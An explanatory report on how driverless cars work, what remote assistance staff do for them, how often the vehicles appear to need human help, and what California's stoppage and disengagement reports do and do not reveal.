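# Can driverless cars handle rare, unfamiliar situations without remote human help?

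## What happens when a driverless car asks a person for help?

A driverless car steers, brakes and accelerates through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Several companies now run driverless taxi services, and at least one, Aurora, hauls freight in driverless trucks. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had about 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

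These companies also employ people in remote offices whom the vehicle can contact when its software cannot work out what to do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. Whether the vehicles could do without these people depends on what the people do, which is hard to understand without knowing how the vehicle drives on its own.

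### How the car drives on its own

Engineers call the hardware and software that drive the car an automated driving system (ADS). Its work divides roughly into three jobs. Perception uses sensor readings to identify and locate what is around the car, such as a cyclist ten metres ahead, a red light or a kerb. Prediction estimates where everything that moves will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, together called a trajectory, which the car's controls carry out. The system repeats these steps many times a second. On a Waymo car, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures distances with lasers, and radar tracks speed and still works in fog or heavy rain.

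Programmers once wrote much of this by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a record for a nearby vehicle that held its type, speed and turn signal state, because a programmer had decided that those facts mattered. The planner received no other information about the vehicle. In a learned driving system, training on data replaces many of those decisions. The software reduces each object to a list of numbers, and training determines what the numbers represent. For a pedestrian, they might include the position of the head and arms.

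Waymo still uses maps and written rules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as a "prior", meaning an expectation that the sensors can confirm or correct. The onboard computer can then use its processing for whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo has also added a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that break them. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so the learned and written parts are not clearly separate, but the limits come from physics and the law.

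Driverless car companies differ, at least in their marketing, on how to connect the parts of a driving system. In a modular system, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes a fixed kind of summary to the next. Engineers can test each program alone, but the planner cannot recover information that the perception program left out. In end-to-end training, engineers compare the system's final output with what a good driver did, then send the error signal backwards through the whole network, so perception also adjusts to help the planner. Tesla and the start-up Wayve present their systems as single networks trained this way. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

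Waymo also trains end to end, but keeps distinct parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges sensor readings into objects, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) for scenes that need interpretation, and a decoder that uses the output of both to produce predictions and trajectories. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy, which a system with modules can use. Keeping the parts separate lets engineers check, for instance, whether the system found every object in a scene.

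His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai went further in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car on the road can't just try again. Thirumalai was talking about competitors, and Understanding AI suggests that the differences are probably smaller than either side admits.

### Level 4, and where it applies

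SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that California's rules draw on, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a person supervises constantly, and at Level 3 the system drives but a person must take over when prompted. Driverless taxis are Level 4. FAME's *Level 4* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, defines this as the level at which the automated driving system performs the entire driving task and the fallback when something goes wrong, with no expectation that a user will step in.

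That promise holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed the ADS, such as roads, areas, speeds and weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather.

If the system fails, or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition. *Order to Adopt*, the rules California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Usually that means the car is parked out of traffic, but the definition requires only that it be stable and stopped, so a car halted in its lane could arguably qualify.

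An ODD limits where and when a car drives, but it does much less to limit what the car encounters there. A sunny, fully mapped street can still hold a burning vehicle, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a row of knocked-over cones. Each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet runs into some of them all the time. People in the field call this the long tail. At Waymo's early-2026 rate of over four million miles a week, an event that happens once in a million miles comes up about four times a week.

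### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where an odd arrangement of cones signals a lane closure without making clear which lane is closed. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, adds details: two lanes narrow to one, some cones are out of line and others lie on their sides. A human driver would slow down, look at the overall pattern and watch what the cars ahead do. The car's map is little help because it shows both lanes open.

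A driverless car sends a request for help when its software has low confidence, for example when it has two interpretations of the traffic cones ahead and neither is clearly more likely. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's reply to a US senator that its system also sends requests in ambiguous situations where it could confidently continue without an answer.

The car sends a narrow question, such as which lane a set of cones closes. Waymo's dispatching software passes it to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent can watch live video from the exterior cameras and look at a three-dimensional rendering of what the car's software has detected. Because the agent has not been following the car, they can also rewind the feeds to see what happened before the request.

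The car keeps driving itself while it waits for a reply. Miller says it typically slows and moves to the side of its lane if it can. Waymo says only that the automated driving system stays in control and keeps making decisions with the information it has. McNamara wrote that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

If the agent replies, they may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a path for the car to consider. The signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds one way from Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, including the time the agent spends looking and thinking.

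The car's software then checks the answer. According to Miller, it looks at whether the sensors have a clear view of the left lane, whether anything is in it, and whether the advice falls within safety limits. If the advice passes these checks, the car goes; otherwise it can ask again or stay where it is. McNamara describes a real case in which a car held off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

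This check catches a path that leads into an obstacle far more reliably than it catches a person's misreading of the scene. The sensors detect a cyclist in the proposed path, but they may not reveal that the person misread the cones, because both lanes can be empty and the sensors had already failed to settle the question when the car asked for help. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated one such case, in which a Waymo car acted on an agent's wrong information and illegally passed a stopped school bus.

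Waymo says that if no answer comes, its cars can keep driving safely until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Sometimes a car stops and cannot start again by itself, even with advice, so Waymo's roadside staff go to it and drive it away.

### What each company allows its staff to do

California's rules distinguish between two jobs that the term "remote operator" covers. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. SAE makes the same distinction, and Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021) adds that SAE does not consider remote driving a type of automated driving.

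On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies which of the two their staff do. The table summarizes their replies, which they sent between 17 February and 26 March.

| Company | What remote staff may do | May they drive the vehicle? | If the link or the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane, propose a path | No, though a tool exists to move a stopped car at 2 mph | Car finds a place to pull over |
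| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short way, reboot systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not described |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | Car can pull over without help |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the car proposes | No | Not described |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | Car brings itself to a safe state |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
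| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No | Car moves to, or stays in, a safe position and stops |

Tesla is the exception. Karen Steakley, who signed its reply, wrote that operators may take direct control only after every other available action has failed and only if the car's software grants access. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take over, and the software then limits it to 10 mph. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a car out of a bad position immediately, instead of everyone waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. Miller reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also have operators who can drive their vehicles remotely. Network delays mean that a remote driver always sees the road late, and Waymo says it avoids remote driving because such delays matter far more for driving than for giving advice.

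Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but a person who picks the moment and the steering angle is doing something close to it.

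Researchers also have trouble separating remote assistance from remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes them by how information flows between the person and the vehicle. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, counts drawing a trajectory for the car as assistance, but acknowledges that an earlier classification put it under remote driving and that the transition between the two is fluid. Several companies in the table let their staff suggest paths. When these companies say that staff "cannot drive", they mean that staff cannot operate the steering or pedals, but staff can still have considerable influence over where the car goes.

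### A safety driver, and a person who fetches the car

Remote staff do a different job from a safety driver, the person who sits in the driver's seat during testing. California requires safety drivers to monitor the road and the system, and to be able to take over immediately. They can therefore catch a mistake that the software has not detected. Waymo's remote agents cannot be relied on to do this, because they wait for requests instead of watching the cars. About 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which is too few to watch every car. Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but they too get involved only when a vehicle sends a request.

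Sending someone to retrieve a stopped car is slow, because the car stays where it is until that person arrives and drives it away. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents remote assistance largely as a way to avoid the expense and delay of sending someone.

California now requires companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the new term, "vehicle immobilization," means a stop in an active travel lane after which the car cannot continue and somebody must retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A stop does not count if advice gets the car moving again.

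### Help to avoid harm, and help to keep moving

Newly Possible sorts automated features partly by whether a person might have to drive "to maintain safety" or "to reach your destination." Remote help can be divided the same way. A vehicle has a safety need when somebody could get hurt unless a person steps in. It has a service need when, without help, it would sit somewhere safe and the passenger would be late. By definition, a Level 4 vehicle can have service needs but not safety needs.

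The companies maintain that all their vehicles' requests for help are service needs. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety requirements cover the case in which a specialist never responds, and that the truck should be no less safe when that happens. McNamara wrote that Waymo does not design its requests for real-time collision avoidance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) objects that this argument assumes a car can always reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. It warns that when a car cannot, a slow answer could result in a tragedy instead of a safe manoeuvre.

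The objection has some support in the companies' designs and in the rules. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a car stranded beside fast traffic, and Tesla justifies remote driving by the need to move a car out of a "compromising position". Both are safety needs, or close to it, even if they arise rarely. California's definition of a remote assistant includes a person who alerts the automated driving system that it must fall back to a minimal risk condition, which is clearly a safety task. A stop that only delays the passenger can also endanger a patient in an ambulance behind the car, and the state's immobilisation reports must record whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

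A useful way to tell whether a car needed help for service or for safety is to ask what would have happened if the connection had failed when it sent its request, since the request's label doesn't settle this. If the car with the cones would have pulled into a side street and waited, it needed help only for service. It needed help for safety if it would have stopped in the only open lane with a fire engine behind it, or driven into the closed lane among the road workers. The test can't be applied when the car misreads the cones with high confidence, because then it sends no request and nobody in the remote office is watching.

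## How often do driverless cars need human help?

The public does not know how often driverless cars request human help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the figure in letters in February 2026, and his office says all seven refused to give it. Outsiders can still set rough limits on the figure using the number of agents Waymo has on duty, what the taxi company Cruise disclosed in 2023, and California's rules on reporting cars that stop and can't continue.

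### What the companies said instead

Markey asked how often remote sessions start, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them end with human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan.

Tesla did not say in its reply how often its cars need human help, and Karen Steakley attributed such omissions to trade secrets. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". Zoox gave no figure, and Nuro's James Owens wrote that publishing operational details could create security vulnerabilities. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility argued that the company's rate keeps changing as its technology improves. DuPuis added that no standard defines these metrics, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

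Motional came closest to an answer. Samuel Wempe wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual static obstacles, and that better lane changing and avoidance have since cut the proportion to about 6%. But the proportion could fall either because the cars need less help with obstacles or because they need more help with other things. Suppose the cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, the total over the same distance is now about 11. But obstacles would also make up 6% if the cars still made 90 requests about them and 1,410 about other things. The first explanation is much more plausible, but the percentages alone can't confirm it.

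In Waymo's letter, McNamara wrote that the company tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing, and that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile. The letter gives neither the old rate nor the new one, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

McNamara said the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" for two reasons. The cars keep improving, so requests do not rise in proportion to miles driven. They also resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

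These are good reasons not to judge Waymo by a raw total, but they don't explain why it withheld the data Markey asked for. A rate per mile would account for the growing fleet, and the proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan would account for the requests that didn't. McNamara also objected that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. That may well be true, but then the public could presumably learn something about that progress from the data too.

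Markey's staff argue that cars that frequently get help "still rely heavily on human intervention", even when nobody is steering them remotely. They want the frequency published so that lawmakers and the public can judge the companies' claims of autonomy and the safety risks. They are most concerned about Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely.

Their argument is stronger on autonomy than on safety. A high rate of answered requests would show that the service, as it now runs, needs its staff, but not that the cars are dangerous. A car that has staff check its decisions every few miles could easily be safer than one that almost never requests help.

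### What 70 agents could answer

On 17 February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drive over four million miles a week. Waymo had kept such numbers confidential until that week, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. The disclosure does not include how often the vehicles request help, but the number of agents puts an upper limit on that rate, because each agent can answer only so many requests in a shift.

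A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 agents supply about 42.3 million seconds of attention a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each of the four million miles driven. Assuming an answered request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could answer one every 2.8 miles if they were always busy, or one every 9.4 miles if they were busy 30% of the time. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride they give, so agents who were busy 30% of the time could answer roughly one request per ride.

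The 30 seconds and the 30% are assumptions. McNamara wrote only that the average time between a request and its answer is "a matter of seconds". The table shows how many miles the fleet would drive per answered request under other assumptions.

| Agent's time per request | Agents busy 100% of the time | Busy 30% of the time | Busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 3.1 miles | 9.4 miles |
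| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 9.4 miles | 28 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 38 miles | 113 miles |

The 100% column is a theoretical limit. Requests arrive unevenly, and a car in traffic needs an answer soon, so Waymo has to keep some agents free. Agents are also allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, so the 70 people are not interchangeable. The 70 also include the event response team, whose members spend part of their time on collisions, calls with the police and towing.

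This calculation gives an upper limit only for requests that a person answers. Requests that the car resolves before an agent responds take little or no staff time, so the cars could send any number of them without Waymo hiring more people. If the cars resolved 80% of their requests alone (another assumption, since Waymo says only "a vast majority"), one answered request every 9.4 miles would mean one sent every 1.9 miles.

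Some of the requests agents answer also have nothing to do with driving. McNamara's examples of simple tasks are checking whether anyone is in the car and whether the car is clean. If each Waymo ride required one such 30-second check, those checks alone would keep the agents busy about 30% of the time, which would account for the entire middle estimate.

So the staffing figures are compatible with agents giving driving advice several times per ride, and also with their giving it rarely.

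### Cruise's figures from 2023

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to two people familiar with its operations. The newspaper also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. The report came soon after California suspended Cruise's permits following a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

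Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the mileage figure counted sessions started by the cars, including many that the cars resolved before a person looked. He said the cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars started a session every four to five miles, and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle covered operations staff in general, so the two staffing figures do not contradict each other.

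Cruise's figures provide a rough check on the assumptions in the Waymo estimate. At an average of 10 mph, which is a guess at city speeds, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to drive the four to five miles between sessions. If it was in a session for 2% to 4% of that time, a session lasted about 30 to 70 seconds. If each session also occupied one assistant from start to finish, assistants with 15 to 20 cars each were busy 30% to 80% of the time. The Waymo estimate's assumptions of 30 seconds and 30% are therefore at the low end of these ranges, although a session that the car resolved by itself may have taken none of the assistant's time.

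Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles work out to one for every 43, which is two to three times as many cars per person as at Cruise. Waymo's cars probably do need less help than Cruise's did, but the gap is smaller than these ratios suggest, because Cruise's ratio covered only cars in driverless operation, while Waymo's covers the entire fleet, including any cars that are charging or parked. The request rates are even harder to compare, because Cruise counted every session its cars started, while the Waymo estimate covers only the requests that people answered.

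### California counts stops

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires driverless taxi companies to report how often a car stops and cannot continue without help, whether or not it sent a request. The commission issues the permits that let these companies carry passengers.

The decision defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a vehicle has stopped for a specified time and cannot proceed without outside assistance. The company must file a separate record of each stop of two minutes or more in passenger service. The record gives the location and duration, whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus or an emergency vehicle, whether it had a passenger, and how the stop ended. For stops of 30 seconds or more, the company reports only monthly fleet figures, such as the average and median time until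 the car moved again.

"Outside assistance" includes remote advice, so the term covers a car that waits two minutes at a confusing row of cones and drives on after an agent replies. That stop would not count as a "vehicle immobilization" under the Department of Motor Vehicles' newer rule.

The measure overstates the need for help in some cases. It counts time from when the vehicle stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason. If a car waits 90 seconds at a red light, then can't move because the junction is blocked, and gets advice 40 seconds later, the stoppage is recorded as 130 seconds, although the car needed help for only the last 40. Waymo has also objected that, without expert review of each event, nobody can be certain that every stopped car needed the advice it received. A car stuck behind a queue might have moved off without advice when the queue did.

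The measure also leaves out any advice a car receives while moving and any stop shorter than 30 seconds. Waymo's agents usually answer within seconds, so the measure could miss most of the help they give.

The definition was a compromise. The commission's staff had proposed that companies report every time a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that somebody had to retrieve, arguing that many other stops indicate no problem. San Francisco suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful, even though not all calls indicate a problem. Those reports would have come close to providing the rate Markey later asked for.

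### Which of these figures are public

The California Public Utilities Commission publishes Waymo's quarterly reports but redacts some fields while it reviews the company's claims that they are confidential. The commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, last updated in August 2026, has a note to this effect beside every report on Waymo's commercial service from spring 2022 to the April–June quarter of 2026. Zoox has made similar claims about its recent reports in the state's pilot programme. Pilot companies that give fewer than 300 rides a quarter do not have to report stoppages.

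In a January filing, Waymo (2026) said its claims cover the fleet-wide stoppage data. It has released one count, for the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when its cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a company representative had declined to give the number at a hearing three weeks before Waymo released it. Because the blackout was exceptional, the count doesn't show how often the cars stop on an ordinary day.

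San Francisco cannot see where the stops happened or how long each lasted. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city asked the commission to reject the confidentiality claims because the stops happen on public roads and emergency planners need the details.

The mileage, by contrast, is largely public. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the California filings, counts at least 4.2 million trips and 28 million miles by Waymo's cars from April to June 2026. Anyone with the number of stops for that quarter could calculate a rate.

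Two monthly figures on the commission's list could be enough to estimate the number of stops lasting 30 seconds or more: the number of cars people had to remove by hand, and the percentage of those stops that ended that way. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimate. If staff removed 20 cars in a month, and that was 4% of the stops, there were about 500 stops. Waymo's confidentiality claim covers both figures too.

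### When the car decides to ask

Even if every company published how often its cars request human help, the company with the lowest rate would not necessarily have the most capable cars, because each company decides when its cars should request help.

A driverless car can request help less often without driving any better. Suppose its software gives each decision an accurate confidence score, so that decisions with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The company first sets the car to request help whenever its confidence is below 95%, and it sends 100 requests over some distance. The company then lowers the threshold to 80%, and the car sends 20 requests over the same distance. It now handles the other 80 situations without help. If its confidence in those decisions averages 90%, about eight will be wrong, and a person would have caught some of those errors.

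Companies differ in what triggers a request for remote help. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request even when their software has high confidence. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so the company could reduce requests by approving more behaviour in advance. At Tesla, either the car or a passenger can start a remote session.

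The rate at which driverless cars request help can change for reasons other than driving skill. For example, Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo told reporters that these checks date from its early deployment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a whole area as being without power. This gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, though they may be no better at interpreting the junction itself.

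Waymo's "materially reduced" rate could therefore have several causes. McNamara credits improvements to the automated driving system, and given how much the service has grown, better driving probably explains much of the reduction. But a company can also reduce requests by dropping a check it now considers unnecessary. That may be a good decision, but it needs different evidence, showing that the cars were already handling those situations correctly.

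California's stoppage measure depends less on what triggers a request for help, since requests made while the car keeps moving aren't counted. The trigger still matters somewhat, because a car that has to wait for confirmation stays stopped until somebody replies.

### What a comparable figure would need

DuPuis is right that the companies' current numbers are not comparable. To make them comparable, companies would need to use the same definitions and count separately the requests that vehicles send, the requests that people answer, and the answers that change what the vehicle does. They would also have to leave out cleanliness checks and other questions unrelated to driving.

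Comparisons also depend on whether rates are given per mile or per hour. If a truck averaging 60 mph on a freeway and a taxi averaging 10 mph in a city each send one help request an hour, the truck's rate per mile is one-sixth of the taxi's. A fair comparison would use similar roads, or at least give rates per hour as well as per mile.

Even then, the counts would not show which requests the vehicle needed to make. To find out, reviewers would have to judge what would have happened if nobody had answered. This is close to the expert review that Waymo described as necessary for judging stoppage events. Reviewing every request would take a lot of work, but a random sample would be enough, and the companies already log their sessions. With a sample of 400 requests, reviewers could estimate the proportion in which help was necessary to within about five percentage points.

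The same reviewers would have to look at ordinary driving in which the car sent no request. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by programming its cars to request help less often when uncertain, and any resulting mistakes would not appear in the request log.

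## What do disengagement reports show?

Between 2014 and 2026, California required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements, which are instances when a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required a person to drive. Claims Journal (2020) described the figures as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. A low rate is weak evidence that a car needs little human help, partly because a car can get remote advice all day without recording a disengagement.

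### Who decides what counts

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. Until 2026, holders of either testing permit reported their miles and disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. For each disengagement, they gave the date, the type of road, who initiated it and a short description of the cause.

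California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies did not have to report disengagements in deployment. The reports therefore leave out Waymo's ordinary taxi rides, although its cars drove over eight times as many miles in California from April to June 2026 as its test cars did in all of the 2025 reporting year.

The rule covered takeovers needed for safe operation, and each company decided which ones qualified. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and leaves out the cases in which nothing bad would have happened.

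Filtering by simulation is a sensible way to remove takeovers by nervous drivers, but it makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two companies each have 100 takeovers, ten of which prevented something bad. A company that filters by simulation reports ten disengagements, while a company that counts every takeover reports 100. The filtered number also depends on whether the simulator correctly predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

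A request for remote assistance normally doesn't count as a disengagement, because the car stays in autonomous mode. The old reporting form let companies name a remote operator as the person who ended autonomous mode, but in 2022 they attributed all 8,216 disengagements to the safety driver or the automated driving system.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

California's DMV dropped disengagement reporting in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding the reports and asked for a narrower measure.

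| Stage | Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Disengagements, yearly | System failures and hard braking, monthly |
| Testing without a safety driver | Disengagements, yearly | Immobilisations and hard braking, monthly |
| Deployment of Level 4 vehicles | No disengagement reports | Immobilisations, quarterly |

Companies must also report crashes and miles at every stage, and pass on the notices that police issue when a car appears to break a traffic law. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly report.

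The closest replacement for a disengagement is the "system failure", short for "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The DMV defines it as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During testing, a company reports a system failure only if the safety driver takes over in response.

The new measure should include fewer needless takeovers, but it may also exclude those most relevant to unfamiliar situations. If a car misreads a police officer's hand signals while its sensors and software work as designed, it's not obvious that anything has malfunctioned. Khan and colleagues summarize an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021, which attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies, such as missing an object or predicting the wrong path for one, and only 14% to faults.

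The new reports could leave out most of what the old ones covered if companies read "malfunction" narrowly. The DMV says it wants data on "actual performance issues", which suggests a broader reading. Hard-braking reports may include some of the omitted cases, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

### The latest figures by company

The last annual release covers December 2024 to November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than nine million miles in California. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

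| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.016 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.052 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.55 |

Zoox's rate looks three times as good as Waymo's and over 90 times as good as Nuro's. The DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and differences in what companies count could account for some of these gaps. Zoox's rate is also based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen at random, equally capable cars could easily have had 12 or 30.

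Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, which Consumer Watchdog misread as showing that it "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". Some stretches were probably much longer than the average and others much shorter. The group's comparison with the previous year, when the average was 2,044 miles, is sounder. Worse software could explain the decline, but so could harder tests, since Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and Lucid.

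Tesla can't be compared on this measure. CBT News reports that Tesla's California service uses human drivers with driver-assistance software, and the DMV does not require disengagement reports for systems below Level 3.

### Two similar rates in 2019

In 2019, Waymo and Cruise reported similar disengagement rates, at 0.076 and 0.082 per 1,000 miles, but the companies' later histories were very different.

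Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023, after California regulators accused it of misleading them about a crash in which one of them dragged a pedestrian. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, according to NBC Bay Area. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to its safety page.

A 2019 disengagement rate could not reasonably be expected to predict a crash four years later, or how a company would deal with regulators afterwards. Waymo's record is more relevant to unfamiliar situations. Its disengagement rate was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2019, but in November 2026 the DMV barred its cars from California freeways until the company shows they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)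 reported that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame.

### What causes disengagements

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, began with all 159,840 disengagements that companies reported from September 2014 to November 2018. They discarded about 147,000 reports from two companies because these described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". Further exclusions, such as planned tests and cars outside their operational design domain, left 5,731 disengagements, under 4% of the original number. Safety drivers initiated 75% of these, and remote operators initiated two.

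Khan and colleagues studied 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. They sorted the descriptions by hand and counted how many reports used each one. They also tested whether language models could do the sorting. For each 2023 description, they gave Google's Gemini Pro similar, already labelled descriptions from 2022 as examples. The model matched the human label for about 95% of reports, but only for 74% to 78% of descriptions when each different wording counted once. The first figure is higher largely because companies often reused stock phrases that the model labelled correctly.

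Researchers with access to a car's full logs can learn much more. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues drove a Volkswagen van with open-source software around a suburban route 26 times, covering 236 km. An expert reviewed the recordings leading up to each of the 30 disengagements. The table shows the share of disengagements by cause in all three studies.

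| Cause | Boggs and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Seegert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 21% | 17% | 40% |
| Prediction | No separate category | 24% | No separate category |
| Planning | 35% | 21% | 27% |
| Control | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| Hardware, software or system | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Locating the vehicle | No separate category | 9% | 3% |
| Other road users or surroundings | 12% | 1% | No separate category |
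| Overcautious safety driver | No separate category | No separate category | 20% |

In all three studies, at least half of the disengagements came from problems with interpreting the scene or deciding what to do, rather than with steering, braking or broken equipment. The percentages for more specific causes are much less reliable. In Khan and colleagues' data, planning problems fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction problems rose from 19% to 30%. But Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and its reports shifted the same way. The apparent industry trend was therefore largely a change at Apple, either in its cars or in how it described their problems.

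The van in the German study needed a person about every 8 km, so its results are weak evidence of how often commercial cars fail. But the reviewer could use the logs to distinguish kinds of event that are easily confused in a short description. In some cases, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the van stopped safely but could not find a way around. A remote operator resolved five such deadlocks. In six other cases, the safety driver took over unnecessarily while the van was driving safely and legally.

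### How many descriptions identify an unfamiliar situation

None of these studies counted the descriptions detailed enough to identify an unfamiliar situation, but the number is probably small. Khan and colleagues found only 542 different descriptions in the 14,778 reports, about 4%, and some of those may not be detailed. Bosch wrote 137 of the 542, mostly about control problems. For 2022, only a few descriptions were detailed enough to work out the driving scenario, such as a lane blocked by construction.

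Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 2019 and attributed 61 to perception, with descriptions such as "failure to detect an object correctly", according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. That description doesn't show whether the situation was rare, because it could mean that the car missed a fairly unusual obstacle, such as a mattress lying in the road, or that it made a basic error, such as missing a parked van.

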